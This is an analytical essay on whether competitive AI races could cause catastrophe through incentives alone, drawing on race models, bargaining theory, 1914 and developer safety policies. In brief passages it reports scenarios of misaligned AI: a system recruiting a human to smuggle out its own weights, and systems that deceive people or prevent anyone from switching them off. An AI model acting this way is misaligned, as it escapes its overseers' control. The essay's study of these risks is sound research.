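# Could an AI race cause catastrophe without misuse or misalignment?

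## What would count as a catastrophe caused by competition alone?

In an AI race, companies or states each speed up building or using artificial intelligence for fear of falling behind. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. Some governments openly describe themselves as being in such a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a US commission that urged Congress in 2024 to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title.

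People who worry about AI races mostly worry that racing makes other dangers worse. A laboratory in a hurry tests less, so it is more likely to release a system that malfunctions or pursues goals of its own. It may also guard its models badly, which could let a terrorist steal one. In both cases something besides the race goes wrong. A harder question is whether racing could cause a catastrophe when nobody wants to hurt anyone and every AI system does what its users want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Humanity permanently losing control over its own future would qualify.

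### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided the dangers into misuse, where people with bad aims use a powerful tool, and accident, where systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who gave the order or the machine that failed. They argued that changing that person or fixing that machine would often barely change the risk, because the situation would push the next person to do much the same thing. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. They called this focus on the situation a structural perspective, using "structure" as social scientists do, to mean the incentives and relations within which people act.

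Their small example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

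Google DeepMind later took up the idea in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025), which describes four areas of risk. Misuse happens when a user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment happens when the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, so a loan-scoring program with a learned bias against a minority counts as misaligned. A mistake is a harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance, and burns it out. Structural risks arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact and cause harm that changing one person's behaviour,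 one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

Under that definition of misuse, a government that builds its own system and orders it to destroy a city has not misused it, because the developer intended the harm. That may suit a company deciding which customers to block. A wider definition works better for asking whether a disaster needed malice, one in which misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, whoever built it. Shah and colleagues also write that the causes of structural harm stretch over long enough periods that people could in principle counteract them. This description fits a society that slowly hands its decisions to machines, but it fits a war that breaks out within weeks poorly, unless the years of arming beforehand are included.

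They also warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a human accomplice to smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. They define structural risks but set them aside, because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They also set mistakes aside, because ordinary safety engineering should cope with them. This is a sensible way for a company's engineers to divide up the work, but it leaves open how much danger the excluded risks pose.

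### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's larger example is the First World War. On one well-known reading, railways helped turn a quarrel over Serbia into a general war, although the trains ran as their owners intended and most decisions were defensive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives, explains how this could have worked. The continental powers had conscript armies of millions and needed trains to bring them to the frontier. Europe's track had tripled since 1870, to 180,000 miles, and a double line that carried 12 trains a day in the Franco-Prussian War could now carry 60. In that war the Prussians had got 462,000 soldiers to the border to face 270,000 French, and had more or less won before the fighting began.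 Planners fixed their timetables long in advance because nobody can improvise the movement of an army that size. Germany's Schlieffen Plan went furthest, calling for the army to beat France quickly and then travel east by train before Russia had finished mobilising. In a crisis, each government had to mobilise at once or risk giving its rival a lead, and an order given as a precaution could look to the other side like the start of an attack.

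Historians have never agreed that this is what happened, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Derrick also gives the rival view that the alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list six answers to who caused the war. In some of the versions that blame Germany, it blundered into the war, and in one it chose to fight.

Historians were still actively debating the war's origins in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the governments had given so little thought to the terms of a settlement. Dale Copeland argues that Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because they expected Russia to outgrow them, and that France and Russia mobilised only because they rightly saw war coming within days. Stephen Schuker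 blames Germany even more, arguing that nobody was threatening it and that its rulers invented an excuse to strike first. If Schuker is right, 1914 is a poor example of a war without an aggressor. The war also killed roughly 20 million people, well short of 100 million. The example is still useful for illustrating the mechanism, which would be worth understanding even if Taylor was wrong about 1914.

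### An argument about words

The AI researcher David Krueger disliked dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse even more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe did. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that most existential risk from AI ("x-risk", roughly the risk of human extinction) is structural, like climate change. He thought that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a supervillain. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people will accept some risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. He later added that he minded the words less than the habit of treating them as the only two options.

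Several readers understood the words differently. Rohin Shah, who went on to lead the DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wanted a word for an AGI doing something its makers never wanted, because newcomers keep assuming that every story of AI disaster has a villain. Byrnes agreed, though, that some catastrophes would be neither accidents nor misuse by his definitions. In his example, two countries at war each have an AGI, the generals on each side tell theirs to help win, and the combined efforts of the two systems kill everybody.

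In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an earlier post that Krueger recommends as a primer, Clarke and Whittlestone tried to make the new term more precise. They treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given danger. On this view, incompetence and bad incentives both contributed to the Uber crash. They also point to cases without malice or incompetence, such as stories in which capable and decent people hand over control to AI systems step by step because anyone who refuses falls behind.

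One of the two authors later replied to a comment that the scheme was mostly "unnecessary/confusing abstraction", and kept only the point that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of them. That point is probably the most useful in the dispute, because we can then ask what would still go wrong without malice or incompetence.

### How incentives do harm unaided

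Without misuse or misalignment, the remaining problem would be one of collective action, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race to AGI this way. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Whoever reaches AGI alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else. The numbers are scores for how good each outcome is for each side, and only their order matters.

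| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons, saying the United States would go down that path only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and American forces could not keep up.

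Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this table to show how advocates of racing see the world, but they think two of its payoffs are wrong. If both sides race, the racers themselves face several risks of catastrophe, so they cut that payoff from 2 to 1. A small lead may not bring domination, since rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre, so they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. With these payoffs, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and mutual restraint becomes possible.

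This restraint is fragile, however. On the revised numbers, racing and holding back have equal payoffs if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A side with any doubt about the other therefore still has a reason to race. They reply that a state's own choices partly create this doubt. Racing makes its rival likelier to race, while a state that holds back can use deterrence and agreements to keep the rival from starting. They also note, but do not pursue, the possibility that extinction might be much worse than losing. If a two-sided race were bad enough, a state would do better to hold back even if it were sure its rival was racing.

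A payoff of 2 or 1 is a worse outcome, but the number alone does not make it a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several arguments for a payoff of 1, the main one being a list of five risks. Two of these involve misalignment or misuse: a takeover by misaligned AGI and the malevolent use of an AGI that obeys its owner. The other three are preventive war, a chain of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. The question is whether competition could cause any of these three, or something like them, on a catastrophic scale without malice or a failing system at any step.

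### The competition-only test

One can put this as a test with three conditions. A scenario passes the competition-only test if:

1. no actor means harm;
2. every AI system does what its operator intends;
3. the disaster would not happen without the competition.

A fair test of whether competition caused a catastrophe keeps the people and the technology as they are and removes only the rivalry, for instance by supposing an agreement that both sides can rely on. Comparing against a world that never had any rivalry would be too generous, because powerful AI might not exist there for decades, and every AI disaster would then count as the race's fault. Some harms could still occur without rivalry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the erosion of privacy among AI's structural effects, and a single firm with no competitors could cause it. Structural risk is therefore broader than risk from competition.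 A catastrophe can also meet the condition even if competition is not its only cause.

The condition that "no actor means harm" allows actors to be motivated by fear. A state that arms because it expects an attack does not want anyone dead, and neither does a company that releases a product early to avoid bankruptcy. A defensive first strike is much harder to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might threaten the nuclear forces a state would use to retaliate, which could push even a defensively minded state to escalate first in a crisis. The fighting might not involve an AI system, so nobody need have misused one, but someone would have launched missiles on purpose.

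On a strict reading, leaders who order a strike out of fear mean harm, whatever their reasons, so the scenario doesn't count as a catastrophe caused by competition alone. But hardly any war could then count, since somebody orders an attack in almost every war, so the strict reading seems to settle the question by definition. On a looser reading, people mean harm only if they want it for its own sake or for gain, so a strike out of honest fear could count. That reading is easy to abuse, because aggressors nearly always say they are afraid, and sometimes they are. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, finds a "defensive aggressiveness" in Germany's chancellor in 1914, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann feared Russia's growing power and closer cooperation between Britain and France, so he took a "calculated risk" and backed an Austrian war against Serbia that might draw in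 Russia and France. He also hoped to gain from it by splitting the alliance against him.

A commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrows from the law a scale that runs from wanting a harm to having no idea of it: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of it), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. Negligence and accident are clearly compatible with meaning no harm. Recklessness is too, in the ordinary sense of the words, since a driver who speeds does not mean to kill anyone. People will disagree about oblique intent. Krueger's developers, who should have known better, can deserve a great deal of blame even if their scenario counts as a catastrophe caused by competition alone.

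"Does what its operator intends" rules out malfunction and misalignment, but it is less clear whether it also rules out poor judgement. Researchers call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. Shah and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that makes a bad decision in good faith because it can read only the digital records, while staff pass on the key facts by word of mouth. On a strict reading, the AI fails the condition because its operator wanted the patient treated well and did not get that, though a lenient reader would accept that it was trying.

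A workable test is whether a better system, in the same position and under the same competition, would have avoided the harm. If so, the disaster counts as a mistake, and the remedy is a better system. If the best judgement available would have led to the same outcome, the fault lies elsewhere. A disaster can still meet this condition when people judged poorly. The Uber car ran as its engineers had set it up, and the misjudgement was theirs. They did not intend the crash, but operators never spell out everything they want, which is why Krueger, replying to Byrnes about the two warring AGIs, suggested that intentions are "best thought of as incomplete specifications".

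Because these terms are loose, a scenario can pass, fail, or pass under only one definition. It passes if it meets all the conditions on every reasonable reading. The gradual handover that Clarke and Whittlestone describe would pass if it could really happen and end badly enough. A scenario fails if it breaks some condition on every reading. Shah and colleagues think mistakes could do severe harm in military settings, because competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. If a faulty system then started a war, the scenario would fail even though a race contributed to it, because a working system would have prevented the war. The war of 1914, with trains standing in for AI, passes under only one definition in Copeland's account, where Germany's leaders chose to fight because they feared decline. In Schuker's account, the threat was hypothetical and the excuse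 invented, so the scenario fails under every definition.

A scenario that fails the test does not show that racing is safe, since the race may be why the system was faulty or the thief got in. But the results do affect what to work on. If no plausible scenario passes, racing is dangerous only because it makes malicious or malfunctioning AI more likely, and enough alignment research and security would eventually remove the danger. If even one plausible scenario passes, solving alignment and stopping every malicious user would not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is already clear, because alignment by itself removes only one of their five risks. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a risk whose description never mentions misalignment may still need a failing system somewhere on the way to catastrophe, and they grant that trustworthy AI could help with the other four.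 We therefore have to check each scenario.

A catastrophe caused by competition alone would also need different remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky action, changing everyone's behaviour together is often the best policy and sometimes the only one. Their precedents are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A single company cannot achieve this by testing its own models more carefully.

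## Do the best-known race scenarios depend on an AI system that fails?

The usual argument against an AI race is that developers in a hurry neglect safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A race would leave less time to work on alignment and divert resources from safety research. It would also hinder cooperation between the United States and China on that research, and encourage secrecy, which hampers public debate about the risks. These effects make a bad system more likely, but they don't explain how a good one could lead to catastrophe, so the argument appears to fail the competition-only test. Formal models of the race can help check whether this is only because of how people phrase the argument.

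### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

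A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Skimping on safety gains a team little when µ is large, because capability mostly decides the race, but a team can win by skimping when µ is small.

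In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position in 2013, since AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) Suppose all n teams choose the same s and one of them cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of about εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster likelier by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

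s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if µ is at least as large as en.

Take two teams, with e and µ both equal to 1. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one of them drops to 0.9, it wins about 59.5 percent of the time, its AI works nine times out of ten, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team faces the same temptation, and the two of them slide down together until they reach 0.5. There the slide stops, because dropping to 0.4 would give a team 0.238 and climbing back to 0.6 would give it 0.243, while staying put gives 0.25. Each team ends up with half of what it would have had if both had been fully careful, and the chance of disaster is one in two. The formula gives very different answers for other cases:

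| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Safety chosen (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

In the worked case, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each of the two teams knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities. Weak teams then know that they have to take risks to win, and evenly matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

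No team in this model means harm, and Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Competition is clearly responsible for the danger, because with an enmity of 0 every team chooses full safety and the disaster never happens. But the model fails the competition-only test by construction. A project ends either in a working AI or in a disaster, so the winner's AI can't do what the team wanted and still lead to disaster. The algebra would allow a few other readings of "disaster", but only the winner's lack of precautions can cause one, which rules out a war started by a losing team. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team would take all of them and there would be no danger.

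### Later models

Most later models keep this feature. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalise the 2013 model to a race between two states, in which the weaker one can win by luck. They add a term for decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. The probability of disaster is still 1 − s. They mention that a state might attack a rival to stop it from getting ahead, but they study only the risks of developing and using the technology itself.

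*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, because its players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe harms both players whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second. The danger again comes from AI that developers have failed to align, and the race matters because of an "alignment tax", the speed a developer loses by testing for safety.

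*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is a partial exception. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A disaster is worse for both sides than losing the race. The paper lists three possible disasters: a weapon malfunctions, a weapon spreads to terrorists or criminals, or the incentives for war change. It illustrates the third with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, in which a state strikes first because AI has made its own missiles easy to find. This could happen without a faulty system or a terrorist.

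The paper's model fits this example poorly, though. In the model, the risk of disaster falls as a state understands the technology better, and reaches zero once the state has fully mastered it. That is a reasonable assumption about a weapon that might malfunction, but a state that had fully mastered tracking its rival's missiles would presumably frighten the rival most. So the text of *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for a catastrophe without a failing system, but the equations describe one that better engineering would prevent.

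### The soldiers' story and the companies' story

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failings and rogue AIs. They describe its causes as environmental or structural, so one would expect their two stories, one about armed forces and one about companies, to show a race causing damage without any of the other three.

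In the military story, AI systems give reliably better advice than officers, and a new weapon leaves less time to respond to an attack. Military leaders automate retaliation because people would be too slow. They know that a malfunction could start a war, and they would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust the other side to hold back. Then "a single system malfunctions", wrongly detects an attack, and retaliates at once. The other side's systems retaliate automatically, and the war ends before anyone works out how it began.

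The system would not have fired if it had read its sensors correctly, so this counts as a mistake and the story fails the test. But after that first error, every other system does what its owners built it to do. Whether such a spiral could start without any malfunction is a separate question. The failure in the story is also an ordinary one. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. That malfunction did not lead to war, and the difference is that a person stood between the alarm and the response. In the story, the arms race has removed that person. A perfect sensor would have prevented the war in the story, but a defence plan that needs perfect sensors is a bad plan, and the leaders adopt it only because they fear their rivals.

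Hendrycks and colleagues also describe leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of extinction rather than near-certain defeat in war. The dangers in this scenario are losing control of weaponised AI and leaking a deadly pathogen from a laboratory, both of which are failures.

The story about companies is harder to classify. Firms give AI systems more and more work because rivals that do so are cheaper and faster. Business speeds up until people cannot follow it, which gives firms a reason to delegate still more, and people eventually lose the skills they would need to run things themselves. Meanwhile, firms keep copying the best-performing systems, unknowingly spreading traits such as deception and self-preservation. The catastrophe comes in the last lines, where the systems' "selfish traits" lead them to pursue their own goals without regard for human wellbeing.

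The ending depends on the word "selfish", which Hendrycks and colleagues use very broadly. They count an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it does not know what a human being is. Such a system may be doing exactly what its owner bought it for, so an economy could be full of AIs that are selfish in this sense without any of them being misaligned. But Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the word to systems that deceive people about their methods or prevent anyone from switching them off. These systems are misaligned, and the final catastrophe needs them, because a merely efficient system has no goals of its own to pursue at human expense. The story as written therefore does not show a race causing catastrophe without misalignment.

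Yet by that point in the story people have already lost "the capacity to look after and govern" themselves, and no AI has yet turned on anyone. A few pages earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same condition arising without selfish traits in the AIs. People hand over work because it is convenient, the resulting complexity makes them hand over more, and they gradually become dependent on AI and lose effective control without a coup. If this could happen, and if competition and not just convenience drove it, it might be an example of a race causing catastrophe without misuse or misalignment. But the passage is only one paragraph long, and the story that follows turns to more familiar threats.

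### Why the faulty system was there

People who regard racing as a danger in itself have a good reply. They say the faulty system is only the last in a chain of causes, and the race explains why someone built it badly or put it in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take this view of the Uber crash, in which engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They accept that more and better engineers might have helped, but argue that someone also has to relieve the pressure on them. Regulators and courts can do this within a country, but no authority can do it between countries.

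Hendrycks and colleagues add older cases of companies neglecting safety under competitive pressure. Ford, facing competition from foreign carmakers, planned the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where a rear-end collision could make it explode. To compete with Airbus, Boeing hurried an updated aircraft to market with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people.

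The reply is right about causes, but these cases still fail the test. The Uber engineers turned off the brake because they worried it was over-sensitive. If it had rarely fired by mistake, they would have had no reason to turn it off, so a better system under the same competition would probably have prevented the death. Some people would still say this case passes, since the car ran as its engineers had set it up. The Pinto and the Boeing aircraft were defective products, so no one could say they pass.

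It is also hard to know how much competition contributed to a given failure. Researchers can set enmity to zero in a model, but they cannot rerun history without rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list disasters that happened without much rivalry, including Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. They say the laboratory was under no significant competitive pressure. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, who cite the same leak as an example of the risks of developing weapons, report that Soviet biologists put performance before safety partly because they feared that the United States would catch up.

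### Rivals in the rulebook

For AI there is more direct evidence, because the safety policy of a leading developer, Anthropic, takes its rivals' behavior into account. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still contained this promise, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The change was less abrupt than it sounds, because earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers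 did not keep similar ones, as a member of its staff points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

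One clause of Anthropic's policy explicitly depends on what rivals do. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose the same dangers anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those companies. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and that in July the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

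This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. In the model, a team's caution depends on what it expects from the other teams. The evidence concerns one company's written intentions, and the company may act more or less carefully than it wrote.

The same document also shows how closely developers tie racing to failing systems. One of its danger thresholds concerns AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons or energy, where fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. The safeguards Anthropic recommends at this threshold protect against users who want to cause harm, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals. But the balance of power could shift without a faulty AI or a criminal, even if every safeguard worked perfectly.

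### How much better safety research would help

Even if the scenarios all need a failing system, two of the models suggest that partial success in alignment research may not be enough to prevent them. In one of Stafford and colleagues' worked examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have when its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Just above that figure, there is a safer equilibrium in which the state that is behind holds off. Research that cut the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each attempt would be safer. Larger improvements do reduce the total risk.

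*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where the danger grows the further the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. It starts from a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research can catch up. In the model, faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. But if the danger rises in proportion to that excess, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly can.

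The temptation to develop AI unsafely can also persist when the risk of disaster is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each player develops AI either safely or unsafely throughout. Unsafe development by both players is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51 percent, and it remains one of two equilibria up to about 92 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs that the experimenters chose, so they are weak evidence about real laboratories, but they illustrate how a large prize for coming first can outweigh a large risk.

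All the standard forms of the argument about cutting corners fail the competition-only test, because a working system would have prevented the disaster in each. But rivalry can still be the reason a dangerous system is running, and it can cancel some of the benefit of safety research. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment can set this argument aside only if the solution takes little enough time and money that developers would use it while a rival was gaining on them.

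## Could well-meaning states go to war over AI?

Even if researchers solved alignment, and every laboratory could apply the solution without slowing down, a government could still fear a rival's AI that worked exactly as the rival intended. That fear could lead to war in two ways. A state might expect the rival's lead to become decisive, and attack while it still had a good chance of winning. Or states might be able to use AI to find each other's hidden nuclear weapons, which would give even a government that didn't want war a reason to fire first in a crisis.

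### Why a rising rival can't buy peace

Wars destroy things that both sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that governments able to negotiate ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.6 from a war and B can expect 0.2, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both as fighting. In this model, the losses from fighting always leave room for such a deal. Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still miss it. They may misjudge each other, because each has an incentive to bluff about its strength, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal later.

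Now suppose that A and B must divide two such prizes, one today and one in ten years, and that B is growing stronger. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war in ten years with probability only 0.2. A war at either time reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war today gets both prizes.

If A fights today, it can expect 0.7 of each prize, less the cost of the war, or 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole first prize today, which is worth 1. When the second prize comes up, A will be weak. A war would then be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so B need not offer more than 0.1. Waiting gives A at most 1.1, so A fights.

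War leaves B with 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, whereas B would have ended up with 0.9 if it had handed over the first prize and A had waited. Both sides would also do better than in a war if B could make a binding promise to give A 0.7 of each prize, which is worth 1.4 to A and 0.6 to B. B could sincerely promise this today, but no court can enforce the promise, and A knows that in ten years B could keep 0.9 of the second prize instead of 0.3.

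Neither state in the example is wicked. A wants only what it could win today, and B only has to bargain as hard as its strength allows. The result depends a little on who sets the terms later. If the two states split the savings from avoiding a second war equally, A would get 0.2 in ten years, and waiting would be worth 1.2, still less than 1.3.

Another political scientist, Robert Powell, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several kinds of bargaining failure have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Changing the numbers in the example shows why the size of the shift matters and which other factors matter.

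| Change to the example | A's chance today | A's chance later | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting today | Most A can get by waiting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Fights |
| B rises more slowly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Waits |
| B is harder to attack | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Waits |
| War is more destructive | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Waits |

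In the last row, A would lose more in a later war than it could hope to win, so B would not have to offer A anything in ten years, but A still waits.

### A lead in AI as a shift in power

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, ask whether the race to AGI could produce a war like this. Their analysis uses four variables (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. The first three variables correspond roughly to the columns of the table. The last is about trust, and in the example A doesn't need much of it. If B hands over the first prize, waiting is at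 least as good for A as fighting, provided A thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will later offer 0.7 when it could get away with 0.1.

According to the study, the risk of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Experts disagree widely about the speed. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Brundage's timetable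 would mean a very fast shift, though Fearon points out in another essay that even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured, and troops trained to use it, before an army can put it to use.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They repeat this finding in the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. One likely reason is that a state with a monopoly has better weapons and so a high chance of winning today, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger one.

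History mostly supports the low estimate. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) explains such restraint partly by noting that leaders usually try to manage crises and that nuclear weapons discourage aggression. In any case, only one of the six ways, preventive war, could pass the competition-only test. Accidents involving AI and bad advice from AI both require a system to fail. The other three require an aggressor, because in them AI gives leaders new opportunities for conquest, makes attacking cheaper, or causes unrest at home that leaders deflect by attacking another country.

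### Sabotage as a deterrent

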